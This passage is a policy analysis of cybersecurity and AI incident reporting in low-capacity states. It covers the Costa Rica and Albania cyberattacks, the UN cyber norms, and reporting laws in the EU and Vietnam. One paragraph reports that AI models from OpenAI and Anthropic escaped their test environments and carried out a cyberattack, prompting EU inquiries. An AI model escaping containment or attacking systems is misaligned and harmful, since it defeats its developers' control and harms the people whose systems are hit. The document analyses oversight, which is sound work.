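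Staffing is the only measure that can be properly compared before and after the attacks. The ministry recorded more than 75,000 attempted attacks in 2026 and counts those that succeed as incidents. Successful attacks more than doubled in a year, but that could be due to more attackers, better detection or more institutions being monitored. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing how many institutions the ministry monitored each year.

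Molina also said that no attack in 2026 had paralysed an institution, as Conti's did. This is good news but weak evidence of improvement. If the chance of a crippling attack were one in four each year, three years in four would pass without one even if nothing had improved. Repeating the auditor's 2022 count after each serious incident would give better evidence, since it would show how many officials could not work and which services stopped.

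Costa Rica fell from 42nd to 77th in the National Cyber Security Index between 2020 and 2023, although it was paying far more attention to cybersecurity by 2023. In 2025, a report by the Inter-American Development Bank and the Organization of American States placed it among the five countries with the most mature cybersecurity in Latin America and the Caribbean. The two rankings use different methods, so comparing them does not show whether Costa Rica's capacity improved.

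Officials show some signs of acting differently now. According to Molina, the ministry shares information about threats with neighbouring countries, and the Dominican Republic's team has blocked attacks that Costa Rica had detected only minutes before. One morning in July 2026, CSIRT-CR was notified of a security event on a server that the Legislative Assembly uses for public services, and the ministry publicly confirmed it the same day (Murillo, 2026, *Evento de ciberseguridad se detectó en un servidor de la Asamblea*). With foreign help, the ministry has also set up a forensic laboratory that it shares with the judicial police and the intelligence service.

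Local government is the largest gap in coverage. Molina said some municipalities have no computer staff. In the institutions his team monitors, he said, it gets an alert and can contain the attack, but elsewhere it arrives after the damage to collect evidence. Although the ministry has given many municipalities security tools, it still cannot intervene during an attack on those that aren't connected to the monitoring centre.

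### Albania and the attackers who came back

On 15 July 2022, attackers disrupted the Albanian government's websites and public services, many of which people used through a single portal, e-Albania. The government brought in Microsoft to lead the investigation, and nearly two months later the company said with high confidence that Iran had sponsored the attack, according to Global Voices. The FBI and the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, also blamed Iran and found that the intruders had entered the network about 14 months before the attack, according to the Middle East Institute's *Iran's Balkan front*.

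The likely motive was Albania's decision to shelter members of the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an Iranian opposition group. An event linked to the group was planned near the port of Durrës that month. CCDCOE's *Homeland Justice operations against Albania (2022)* describes a ransom note that complained of taxes spent on "DURRES terrorists". It also describes a wiper, a program that destroys data, so paying the ransom would not have restored the files.

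On 7 September Albania cut diplomatic relations with Iran. Prime Minister Edi Rama said that the attack had failed, and credited the resilience of Albania's systems and the specialised groups who had helped to defend them (statement reproduced by the United States Institute of Peace, USIP). The services on e-Albania had indeed returned, but the attackers had destroyed government data and gone unnoticed for over a year. Two days after his statement, attackers hit the police. *Albania was hit by a new cyberattack and blames Iran* (Paganini, 2022) reports that the authorities shut down computer systems at seaports, airports and border posts to contain the damage.

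The United States sent a military team as well as civilian investigators. U.S. Cyber Command's *Committed Partners in Cyberspace* (2023) describes the command's first hunt operation in Albania, in which specialists searched the country's networks for intruders with its consent. The Albanian government called the operation "very effective", according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2023). Crisis Group quotes Cyber Command's statement that the team also came home with "unique insights into malicious cyber activity". Both assessments come from governments that took part in the operation.

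CyberScoop's *White House announces $25 million in cybersecurity aid to Costa Rica* mentions a $25 million American grant to Albania in February 2023, in direct response to the attacks. FDD instead reports that "the two nations" pledged $50 million that month, so the higher figure may include Albanian money. Both figures are for promised money, and neither source shows how much was spent or on what.

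In February 2024, within a year of the grant, Albania's Institute of Statistics reported an attack, which the country's cybersecurity authority blamed on Homeland Justice, the group behind the 2022 attacks. It affected 40 computers, according to AP's *Albanian authorities accuse Iranian-backed hackers of cyberattack on Institute of Statistics*. The damage was far less than in July 2022, when services across the government failed, but this doesn't show that Albania's defences had improved, because the attackers chose a different target and may have had a different aim. A better measure would be how long intruders stayed in the network before anyone noticed, which was about 14 months in the 2022 case. An equivalent figure for 2024 would show whether detection had improved.

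### Whether the crisis made the government act

Costa Rican officials say the attacks changed their government's priorities. Paula Bogantes, the minister in charge, told US Southern Command's magazine Diálogo Américas that cybersecurity had not been a national priority before the attacks. The draft strategy refers to a willingness at the highest level to invest political capital, time and money.

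The order of events supports the view that the attacks, more than foreign aid, prompted Costa Rica to act. The country had received foreign training and advice for at least four years before 2022 and still had three staff. After the attacks it committed its own money within months, well before the American donation. The attacks are a likelier cause than the change of president, because two governments of different parties acted within three weeks of each other. The outgoing government ordered ministries on 21 April to follow CSIRT-CR's technical instructions, and Chaves declared the emergency on the day he took office.

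This also suggests that the problem before 2022 was low priority more than lack of money, since a state that could find the equivalent of $25 million for an emergency could have paid for a night shift.

The effects of the crisis are much harder to separate from those of the assistance in what came later. The permanent directorate took shape in 2025, when donated tools were already part of its work, and nobody can observe what Costa Rica would have done after the attack without assistance. Ghana's reforms show that a country can also reform without a crisis.

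### Institutions that changed little after an attack

A cyberattack may not be enough to make an institution careful about security. Costa Rica's Health Ministry was attacked in September 2022 and adopted new security rules. Contraloría General de la República's *Informe de auditoría de carácter especial sobre la seguridad de la información* (2023), a draft audit from the following May, nevertheless found that the ministry did not manage cybersecurity risks and had not made incident handling part of its processes. The audit came only eight months after the attack, so the ministry may still have been improving.

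In January 2023 attackers encrypted 12 servers at Costa Rica's Ministry of Public Works and Transport. In December 2026 Martínez (2026) reported in *Auditoría señala debilidades del MOPT para enfrentar ciberataques* that an audit found that the ministry had still not made its technology rules official or finished a plan to keep critical systems running in an emergency. As one of the 18 ministries, it had been in the first group for donated tools. Outsiders can install monitoring software in a ministry, but its own managers have to decide which services to restore first, who may switch a system off and how staff will work on paper in the meantime. The ministry's leaders evidently put other work first, even after the attack.

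Four and a half years after the Conti attack, Costa Rica still has no cybersecurity act, and Molina calls this a debt. An emergency decree can release money quickly, but it is temporary. A law has to compete for parliament's time after public attention has moved on.

Other countries provide weaker counter-evidence. Uganda wrote a new strategy after its mobile money theft, but a strategy is only the first step. In Guatemala, Prensa Libre's *Ola de ciberataques revela necesidad de blindar infraestructuras críticas en Guatemala* (2026) described a wave of attacks on a state with weak rules, few specialists and little money. That was in June 2026, too recently to tell whether Guatemala will act.

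Costa Rica and Albania are also unrepresentative, because they are well known partly for what happened after the attacks. A government that quietly restores its servers and carries on as before gets little attention abroad. The Biden administration described Costa Rica as one of its closest partners, and Albania is a NATO ally, so another state could suffer equal damage and receive much less help. To test the claim fairly, researchers would have to list all states that suffered comparable attacks, including those not reported abroad, and compare their later staffing and spending with those of similar states that were not attacked.

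Even if crises prompt reform, AI may cause fewer that are noticeable enough to do so. A ransomware attack is hard to ignore because the criminals send a demand and teachers don't get paid. An AI system that wrongly refuses benefits or gives bad medical advice can do harm for years without a president ever having to declare an emergency.

### Help that is ready in advance

Donors have also responded to emergencies by preparing for future ones. *Between Ambition and Pragmatism* (Barmpaliou and Pawlak, 2025) gives examples including a fund that the US Congress created in December 2023, which can pay for both rapid incident response and long-term projects. In 2023, Australia also announced teams to help Pacific governments during cyber crises, and France and Slovenia opened a cyber training centre for the Western Balkans.

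Standing arrangements like these could shorten the delay between an attack and the arrival of equipment, which was probably many months in Costa Rica's case. They help less when a government doesn't know it is under attack. Australia's teams go where a government asks for them, and Albania would have had no reason to ask during the 14 months before July 2022.

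## The United Nations cyber norms and their uneven implementation

Costa Rica and Albania received American help partly because both were close partners of the United States. A state without such partners can still appeal to a United Nations norm that governments should respond when another state asks for help with cyberattacks on its critical infrastructure, such as power, water and hospitals. It is one of eleven norms on how states should behave in cyberspace, which the General Assembly endorsed by consensus in 2015. None is legally binding, so they resemble the voluntary declarations that governments now sign on AI.

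### How the norms came about

Six groups of government experts have worked on cybersecurity for the UN since 2004, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. The fourth group proposed the norms in 2015, and that December the General Assembly called on all member states to be guided by them. The expert groups were small (the last had 25 members), so most governments had no part in drafting the norms. Every state could join the working group of 2019 to 2021, which reaffirmed them.

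In shortened form, and with the UN's letters, states should:

- A: cooperate to make cyberspace more stable and secure;
- B: consider all relevant information after an incident, including how hard it is to establish who was responsible;
- C: not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts;
- D: cooperate against criminal and terrorist uses of technology;
- E: respect human rights online;
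- F: not intentionally damage critical infrastructure in breach of international law;
- G: protect their own critical infrastructure;
- H: respond to appropriate requests for help from states under attack;
- I: take reasonable steps to secure the supply chain of technology products;
- J: encourage people to report software vulnerabilities, and share remedies;
- K: not attack other states' incident response teams, or use their own teams for attacks.

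Most of these norms call for action, and three call for restraint. A government can stop an attack from its territory only if it learns of the attack, so Norm C requires more than the restraint its wording suggests. Because the norm covers only attacks that a government "knowingly" allows, it also gives governments a reason not to look for them, much as Ghana's reporting deadline gives companies a reason not to check their systems.

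### Protecting infrastructure and answering requests

Norm G mostly requires domestic work. A government has to decide which sectors are critical, set minimum security standards for them, audit the companies that run them, and plan how to restore services after an attack. Its own citizens get most of the benefit.

Norm H mainly benefits states other than the one acting on it. It covers requests for help from a state under attack and requests to stop an attack coming from the recipient's own territory, so a small state may have to find and disconnect a server that is doing it no harm. HCSS's *Prioritizing Capacity Building as a Foundation for Cybersecurity and Stability* (2021) argues that attackers route their operations through any weak link, and that many countries lack the means to respond or to cooperate internationally. The norm applies only to "appropriate" requests, and each state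 decides which requests qualify.

### UNIDIR's list of capabilities

In 2023 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous body within the UN, published Dominioni and Persi Paoli's *Unpacking Cyber Capacity-Building Needs Part I*, which lists what a state needs to apply each norm. They drew up the list from agreed UN reports and interviews with diplomats and cybersecurity practitioners, then tested it in two workshops against three threats: ransomware, attacks that flood a network with traffic, and tampering with the supply chain. They intended the list as a minimum and sorted it into five types of capability.

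Suppose ransomware shuts down a port, and the attackers control the ransomware from a rented server in a small state's data centre. The port's government asks the small state to disconnect the server. In the table below, the middle column summarises UNIDIR's list for norm H, and the right-hand column applies it to the port.

| Type of capability | What a state needs for norm H | What it allows in this case |
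|---|---|---|
| Policies and regulations | A national definition of "appropriate requests"; a law on requesting and giving help; written procedures | Officials know whether a port counts and what they may order the data centre to do |
| Processes and structures | A mechanism to receive, judge and answer requests; police who can handle cybercrime | Someone reads the message and passes it to an investigator |
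| Partnerships and networks | Agreements with other states; links with infrastructure owners, vendors and domestic agencies | Officials can confirm who is asking and know whom to call |
| People and skills | Incident responders and other specialists; staff who can manage a request | An analyst checks that the server is the source before anyone switches it off |
| Technology | Tools to detect and disrupt attacks; a secure channel | The two governments can exchange evidence without alerting the attackers |

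As with the resources that make up state capacity, a gap in one type can make the others ineffective. A good law won't help the port if nobody reads its message. Dominioni and Persi Paoli accept that a state can hire outsiders for skills and technology, which makes the list less daunting for small governments, but they don't extend this to law or official procedures. The list has no separate category for money, which is one of the five parts of state capacity. It also covers what should exist but lets each government decide how to provide it, so a state could claim a mechanism for handling requests when it has only one overworked officer and an email address.

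*Unpacking Cyber Capacity-Building Needs Part II*, by Dominioni and Persi Paoli, identifies capabilities that recur across several norms and threats, for states that cannot do everything at once. These include a national strategy backed by law, a working incident response team, an agency with power to investigate, and a named contact point. The paper also gives priority to a public position on how international law applies in cyberspace. A foreign ministry can produce one with a few lawyers, but it would not protect a port from attack. According to the paper, basic precautions could prevent more than 90 percent of cyberattacks. A government with ten specialists might therefore improve its security more by getting ministries to update their software than by working through the norms.

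### ASEAN's checklist

ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, has tried to turn the norms into tasks. Its cybersecurity ministers subscribed to all eleven in principle in 2018, and ASEAN (2025) published an implementation checklist with support from UNIDIR and the UN's disarmament office. The checklist divides each norm into policy, operational, technical, legal and diplomatic steps and suggests which agencies should review them. This helps because diplomats negotiated the norms, but police, regulators and response teams have to apply them. Member states can share their experience through a regional action plan for the norms.

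The checklist has 34 steps for norm G and 23 for norm H. Some are small and concrete, such as acknowledging a request and, if the state can help, indicating when and on what terms. Others are large, such as setting up a threat monitoring centre for critical infrastructure.

ASEAN designed the checklist with small states in mind and does not expect any state to take every step. The checklist has a column for suggested training and exchanges, but none for deadlines, budgets or results. A government can therefore adopt it, take only the easiest steps and say it is implementing the norms. ASEAN's members include both Singapore and much poorer states such as Laos, so this flexibility probably helped them agree on the checklist.

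### What reviewers count as implementation

The European Union seems to have implemented the norms most fully. Pawlak (2026), in *A UN Effect?*, found 55 EU-level laws, policies, institutions and partnerships that help to apply them. For norm G, an EU directive requires important organisations in 18 sectors to manage their risks and report significant incidents. For norm H, the EU has created a reserve of private incident response firms that member states can call on, and by July 2026 it had given Moldova and Ukraine access. Pawlak judges implementation strongest where laws set duties and give an authority the power to audit and enforce, and weakest for the norms that call for restraint, because national security remains the member states' responsibility.

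Pawlak counted a measure if it fitted a norm's aims, even if nobody had adopted it because of the norm. This captures relevant work by agencies that have never heard of the UN list, but it also means that the 55 measures can't show that the norms caused anything. The EU's first network security directive dates from 2016, within months of the General Assembly's resolution, so work on it must have begun before the UN list existed. Pawlak recognises that the evidence may point to a limited UN effect, and suggests as an alternative that the norms have become so embedded that officials follow them without mentioning them. That is possible, but the measures would look the same if the norms had no influence. Interviews with the officials who drafted later laws might help to distinguish these explanations.

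Confidence-building measures are voluntary arrangements, such as exchanges of contact details, that reduce the risk of one state misreading another's actions. *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* (Pleil, 2025) used a stricter scale to review these measures in six international organisations, drawing on public records, media reports and expert interviews. It rated a measure "widely implemented" if a large majority of states applied it or took part in activities aimed at applying it. The lower ratings were "implemented, but not widely" and "not implemented", and a separate category covered measures with too little data.

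Under this scale, joining an exercise can count as implementation. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which has 57 participating states, agreed in 2013 that its members would consult one another when a cyber incident threatened to cause political or military tension. Germany and Switzerland led work on a procedure, and the states rehearsed it in 2024 and 2025. Pleil rates the measure as widely implemented, although no state has yet used it in a real incident. Officials who have practised the procedure are more likely to use it, but an exercise cannot show whether a government would contact a state it suspected of the attack.

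Other measures did less well. The OSCE's exchange of national views on cyber threats is used, but not widely. Pleil found too little evidence to rate a measure on cooperation between national agencies. The West African bloc ECOWAS adopted its measures in 2024 and had not yet begun applying them. Pleil concludes that agreeing on words is easier than acting on them, because negotiators look for language everyone can accept and leave the details for later. The OSCE seems to have reached a similar view in 2017, when it paused adding measures to concentrate on the 16 it had.

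### Assistance that supports the norms

Collett (2021), in *Understanding cybersecurity capacity building and its relationship to norms*, argues that capacity building and norms are linked in three ways. Capacity building supports norms, because a state with trained responders can answer requests it would otherwise have to ignore. It also puts norms into practice, since a government that helps another secure its networks is cooperating in the way norm A describes. And capacity building benefits from norms of its own, such as the ten principles for assistance that the UN working group agreed in 2021. Collett, who used to run Britain's international cyber capacity building programmes, also argues that help does not flow only from rich states to poor ones, since rich states second staff to one another and run joint exercises.

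If assistance such as a training project counts as implementing the norms, the donor can claim credit when the course ends, even if the trainees never answer a request.

Capacity-building projects seldom refer to the norms. Pawlak considers capacity building one of the main ways in which states come to apply them, but finds that governments strengthen cybercrime laws and response teams without connecting this work to the UN. This does little harm to a country whose response team works, but it makes it harder for donors to notice that nobody has funded the work a particular norm requires. *Cybersecurity Capacities for the Application of UN Cyber Norms*, a project of Oxford's GCSCC, found that some of the capacities the norms require had received little attention.

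### Assistance that recruits supporters

Homburger (2019), in *The Necessity and Pitfall of Cybersecurity Capacity Building for Norm Development*, agrees that many states cannot follow the norms without help, but warns that donors can use that help to promote their own interests. Different donors might then teach different versions of the same norm, and the agreement would fragment.

Donors have political aims. The EU has committed €140 million to cyber capacity building and presents it as a way of promoting the rules-based international order, according to EEAS's *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session*. EU Cyber Direct's *United States* describes the US as wanting to promote an open and democratic model of internet governance in Africa. China's assistance and its Digital Silk Road also spread Chinese equipment and technical standards, according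 to EU Cyber Direct, a project funded by the EU, which is a rival donor.

Western governments want states to apply the existing norms, while Russia, Iran and Cuba argue that implementation has become overemphasised and want work on new, legally binding rules. This disagreement gives both sides a reason to recruit other states. Studies of implementation can be partisan too. Pawlak writes that documenting practice is particularly important for the camp that opposes Russia, because it helps answer the charge that the norms have no practical relevance.

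None of this shows that assistance has changed a recipient's position. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* reports that several developing countries at the UN supported the emphasis on implementation while pointing to their limited capacity. They may have been siding with their donors, or they may have wanted help with commitments they had already made. Evidence that assistance had won a government over would be a change in its position after a project began, when similar governments without projects did not change theirs.

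A politically motivated project can still produce a competent response team. The more serious problem may be lost time, if a government with a handful of specialists sends them to conferences on the norms when they could be answering incident reports.

### What universal endorsement achieved

Every UN member state has endorsed the norms, giving governments a common standard that has lasted through a bad decade for diplomacy. The UN's second open working group adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025, even though, as Meyer (2026) writes, rivalry between great powers had outpaced the work on norms. That report led to a permanent UN forum, the Global Mechanism, which held its first substantive session in July 2026. States also have a global directory of contact points. The EU often cites the UN framework when it condemns cyberattacks on its partners, so a victim's allies do not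 have to argue from scratch about what counts as irresponsible conduct.

Agreement on how to apply the norms has been harder to reach. A voluntary checklist of practical actions had broad support in the working group, but the final report only kept it open for discussion. A year later, a delegation at the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* was still proposing to discuss it in more depth. Funding is also unsettled, and many delegations, mostly from developing countries, have urged the new forum to get a UN voluntary fund for capacity building running, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. The forum's thematic groups, one of them on capacity building, are due to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026.

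Endorsing the norms has not ensured that states follow them either. Iran was part of the consensus in 2015, but in 2022 Albania and the United States blamed it for the attack on Albania's public services. If they are right, Iran was unwilling to follow the norms, since a state that can stay hidden in a government's network for 14 months does not lack capacity.

Hardly anyone outside government can tell which states have got beyond the first step of the ladder on the norms that do depend on capacity. UNIDIR surveys states about their own implementation, but by July 2026 Czechia was the only UN member that had published its answers. Norm H would be the easiest to check from outside. The UN could publish how quickly each country's listed contact answered a test message, which would repeat the experiment with misaddressed letters at even lower cost.

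## AI incident reporting in low-capacity states

A few governments have gone beyond voluntary norms like the UN's and made reporting AI incidents a legal duty. The European Union has the best-known law, and Vietnam, a lower-middle-income country, has one that took effect in March 2026.

### Laws, a common format and a database of news

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that sells it under its own name, to report serious incidents to a national authority. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current definition of a serious incident. It is a fault that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the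 environment. As adopted in 2024, Article 73 gives the provider up to 15 days to report after learning of the incident, 10 if someone has died, and two if critical infrastructure is down.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives two main reasons for the duty to report incidents: authorities can spot harmful patterns early, and providers have to answer for their systems. The Commission's accompanying *Reporting Template* (2025) states that filing a report is not a conclusion that the system failed or caused the harm, which should make companies a little less afraid to report.

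The EU AI Act's incident-reporting article for high-risk systems is likely to produce few reports soon. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they will apply to stand-alone systems from December 2027 and to AI inside regulated products from August 2028, and some systems for public authorities have until 2030. The reporting article does not seem to be among the postponed provisions, but it binds only providers of high-risk systems, so it currently applies to almost no one. A separate duty in the Act, which began in August 2025, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to tell the Commission about serious incidents. A poorer state that wants to adopt the EU's reporting system for hospitals and benefits offices can therefore copy the text and the form, but there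 is no experience of running the system to learn from.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents in 2025. It lists 29 items that a report can cover, so that records from different countries can be combined. The European Commission says it seeks to align its own approach with the framework.

The OECD also runs a public monitor, which software compiles from news articles. By mid-September 2026 it listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards, where a hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm. The entries vary widely. The OECD's *Global ChatGPT Outage Disrupts Service Worldwide* (2026), which has an AI-written summary, records a failure that drew just over 250 complaints. Another entry from that September covers a warning about AI by China's minister of state security.

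A ministry with two specialists can use the monitor for free to learn what has gone wrong elsewhere. But an AI fault in a district hospital appears in the monitor only if a journalist reports it. Coverage is probably thinnest in countries with a weak press, many of which also have weak regulators.

### Vietnam's duty to report

Vietnam's law is broader than the EU's in two ways. In the translation published by VGP, the government's news service, as *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a serious incident includes an event that only "poses a risk of causing" significant harm, so near misses count. The law also requires developers, providers, deployers (organisations that use a system in their work) and ordinary users to report serious incidents. A patient who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot is legally required to report it, but nobody could enforce this. The authorities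 can order a system's suspension, recall or reassessment.

The definition also includes harm to public order, which could let officials treat content they dislike as an AI incident. Some cybersecurity laws already have this problem. The law does not cover systems used only for defence and security.

A decree that took effect on 1 May 2026 added the deadlines. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) explains that providers and deployers must send a first report within 72 hours for urgent incidents and within five working days for others. They must keep the relevant logs and follow up within 15 days. Earlier drafts were stricter, according to MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026).

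Vietnam requires all AI incident reports to go through a single national portal. In early June the portal had not opened, and Tilleke & Gibbins, a law firm, found that the government had announced no formal alternative. Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo chính thức* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Science and Technology launched it on 28 August. For almost four months, companies had to report incidents but had no official place to do so. The gap was longer in Ghana, which had a response team for three years before it had an official contact point.

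No count of AI incident reports filed in Vietnam seems to be public. The portal is only three months old, and many systems are not yet fully covered. Systems already in use when the law took effect have 12 months to comply, or 18 if they are in health care, education or finance, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). A hospital tool installed in 2025 may not have to comply until September 2027. Health is also one of six fields on the government's list of high-risk systems, along with education, banking, transport, legal proceedings, and ethnic and religious affairs, according to VOV's *Ban hành danh mục hệ thống AI rủi ro cao trong 6* (2026).

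The portal's listed functions include publishing the results of assessments and of action against violators, but do not clearly include publishing incident reports. A yearly count of incidents by sector, including how many led to a suspension, would disclose no trade secrets and show whether Vietnam has reached the third step of the ladder, where officials act differently.

Vietnam is not a typical low-capacity state. Between December 2025 and August 2026 it passed the law, issued the decree and the high-risk list, and opened the portal, which would be fast even for a rich government. In Brazil, another middle-income country, the Senate approved a bill with a reporting duty in December 2024. The Kenyan and Nigerian bills that Okolo and Raji examined were still before parliament when they wrote. Many governments would also have nobody to receive a report, since independent oversight bodies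 were rare among the countries that Adams and colleagues rated.

### A faulty tool in a public hospital

Suppose a public hospital uses an AI tool that reads chest X-rays and puts the most likely tuberculosis cases at the top of the radiologists' queue. A local company resells the tool, and a foreign developer runs the model behind it. After the developer updates the model, the tool puts some real cases at the bottom.

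An AI incident can be reported only if someone notices it. A radiologist who finds obvious tuberculosis in three scans from the end of the queue may put it down to a bad day, or may not know that software ordered the queue. Robert Opp writes in his foreword to the index by Adams and colleagues that AI enters governments through many separate choices about procurement, vendor platforms and office software. The radiologist's hospital may therefore have no list of the AI tools it uses.

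Someone then has to classify the event. A serious risk to patients is enough under Vietnam's definition, while under the EU's the hospital would have to know that the delay had seriously harmed somebody. If staff treat the case as urgent at 9 a.m. on Monday, the first report under Vietnam's rules is due by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If patients' data also leaked, the hospital must follow the separate rules on personal data too.

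The hospital can do part of the investigation itself. It runs the updated tool on 100 old scans from patients later confirmed to have tuberculosis. The old version had put four of these scans at the bottom of the queue, and the new one puts 17 there. Because the scans are the same, the difference must come from the software. The test takes an afternoon and requires good records and someone who thinks to run it, but no access to the model's code.

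Next, the ministry has to warn other hospitals, which requires knowing who else bought the tool. Finally, somebody has to act, most simply by switching the tool off and reading scans in the order they arrive. A hospital that cut its radiology staff when it bought the tool may not be able to do this.

A national cyber incident team could take on some of this work.

| Step | What a cyber incident team can already do | What it would need to learn or borrow |
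|---|---|---|
| Notice | Run a hotline and an online form | Ways to help staff recognise a wrong answer from a system that seems to work |
| Classify | Sort reports by urgency | Judgement about harm to health, income or rights |
| Report | Receive sensitive files, track deadlines, tell people which logs to save | Which model version, settings and inputs to record |
| Investigate | Establish what changed and when | Statistical tests of outputs; a doctor or benefits lawyer to say which outputs were wrong |
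| Share | Send warnings with limits on who may see them | A register of who uses which AI tool |
| Act | Advise a victim to disconnect a machine | Power to suspend a product; a plan for working without it |

The team is weakest at investigation. Its analysts look for an intruder, but in the hospital nobody has broken in and no machine has crashed. Still, setting up a second office to receive reports and issue warnings would waste scarce staff.

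AI errors would be harder to detect in a benefits office than in a hospital. A person whose claim an AI tool wrongly rejects may never learn that software was involved, and no later diagnosis can show that the decision was wrong. Officials would have to re-examine a random sample of refusals by hand to find the errors.

Sharing reports matters most for faults too rare for one hospital to recognise. If a fault harms one patient in 10,000 and a hospital scans 5,000 people a year, its staff will see one case every two years on average, and each will look like bad luck. Two hundred such hospitals using the same tool would together see about 100 cases a year. Incident reporting therefore looks like a summation good, and a common format is useful even to a country that files few reports.

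### Why the developer has the facts

The hospital's test shows that the update made the tool worse, but not why, or whether hospitals elsewhere have the same problem. The developer can answer both questions from its record of changes, its pre-release tests and complaints from other customers. But the hospital has a contract only with the reseller, which may know little more than the hospital does.

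Under Vietnamese law, the provider of a high-risk system must explain in general terms how it works and supply the logs that inspectors need, but doesn't have to disclose source code, detailed algorithms or the model's parameters. This limit matters less for a ministry with few specialists, which could do little with a model's parameters. A list of recent changes and the results of the developer's own tests would help more. The harder problem is getting a foreign company to answer at all. The law requires a local presence or representative only for certain high-risk systems that need mandatory certification, and Tilleke & Gibbins found that the decree left it unclear how this requirement applies to cross-border services.

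Contracts could fill part of the gap. If another company modifies or integrates an AI system, the amended EU AI Act requires the original provider to supply documentation, disclose known limitations and give technical access for testing. A health ministry could write similar terms into its purchase agreements without waiting for parliament, and withhold payment if the supplier stopped cooperating. This would work only for tools the state buys, not for free chatbots that nurses consult on their phones.

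Even the EU, with far more staff and a large market, has depended on companies for information about AI incidents. Minh Long (2026), in *AI "vượt rào" và hồi chuông cảnh báo an toàn*, reported for Vietnam's state broadcaster that in July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged for the first time that a model had left its test environment and carried out a cyberattack. Anthropic made a similar disclosure. By October, according to The Next Web, the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month.

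The Commission could question the companies because they had disclosed the incidents. Its legal power is also open to dispute, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the incidents. Testing "in real world conditions" is not exempt, but it is unclear whether that includes an agent that reaches real systems by escaping from a laboratory. Vietnam's law covers incidents during a system's "operation", which leaves a similar doubt. A small state whose ministry's systems were attacked might never learn that an AI agent was responsible unless the developer told it.

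According to Thành Hữu's *OpenAI tiết lộ 6 sự cố sai lệch của AI* (2026), OpenAI published six incident reports in September 2026 and promised to report more systematically on models that behave in unintended ways. Any government can read the reports for free, but OpenAI chose which incidents to publish, and outsiders cannot tell what share of the total they represent.

### What happened when states had to report disease outbreaks

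A worldwide reporting duty already exists for disease. Under the International Health Regulations, revised in 2005 and binding on 196 states, a government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing an event that might become an international emergency. Officials ask whether the impact is serious, whether the event is unusual, whether it could spread across borders, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify WHO. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require notification.

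The Regulations, which took effect in June 2007, also required every state to build the capacity to detect, assess and respond to outbreaks within five years. Many governments needed extensions. By November 2014, more than two years after the original deadline, only 64 states, about a third, had told the WHO that they had the required capacities, and they had assessed themselves. Another 81 had asked for more time and 48 had not replied.

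The West African Ebola outbreak began in Guinea in December 2013, but nobody identified the virus until March 2014. The 24-hour reporting rule could not help during those months, because the period starts only when officials assess an event, and they did not yet know they were dealing with Ebola.

In 2016 the WHO introduced joint external evaluations, in which foreign experts and local officials score a country's capacities together, much as in the Oxford cybersecurity reviews. Participation is voluntary, and more than 100 countries have taken part. States still submit annual self-assessments, and *Health security capacities in the context of COVID-19 outbreak* (Kandel et al., 2020) analysed those of 182 countries. Sixty had response capacities at the two lowest of five levels. In 138 countries, detection scored higher than the other capacities, which suggests that governments find it easier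 to learn about an outbreak than to respond to it.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response concluded in 2021 that countries' preparedness scores had failed to predict how well they coped with Covid-19, partly because the scores did not capture political leadership or public trust. An AI readiness score could mislead in the same way.

States that do report can suffer for it. During the Ebola epidemic, nearly a quarter of the WHO's members imposed travel bans or other measures that it had not recommended. When South African scientists identified the Omicron variant in November 2021 and the government promptly told the WHO, many countries stopped flights from southern Africa within days. Fear of similar harm keeps companies quiet about cyberattacks. A country that reports AI failures would probably suffer less, since a faulty X-ray tool is no reason for other countries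 to close their borders, but a government might still hide a failure in its own benefits system to avoid embarrassment.

The Regulations let the WHO act without waiting for governments to report, a feature worth copying for AI. The WHO can take up reports from other sources, including the press, and ask the state concerned to verify them, with a first reply due within 24 hours. The OECD's monitor could collect such reports of AI incidents, but no international body has the authority to require states to verify them.

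In a disease outbreak, the patients and samples are in the country where the outbreak starts, so it makes sense for that country's government to have the duty to report. When an AI system causes harm, the victims are in the country where the harm occurs, but the developer, often abroad, has most of the other evidence. A treaty that copied the 24-hour rule for outbreaks would therefore demand explanations from governments that had no way of getting them. A more suitable treaty would require the state where the developer is based to pass on what the developer knew, and require other states to report only what they saw. The more demanding duty would then fall on the few countries with frontier developers, which are better able to carry it out.

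### Who should receive the reports

A single national regulator, as in Vietnam, gives the public one place to report incidents and can order an AI tool's withdrawal. This is probably the right choice for a large middle-income state. A small state would have to hire AI specialists to handle a few serious cases a year, and would find it hard to keep them. Even with a single portal, a Vietnamese hospital may still have to file separate reports under cybersecurity, data protection or health rules.

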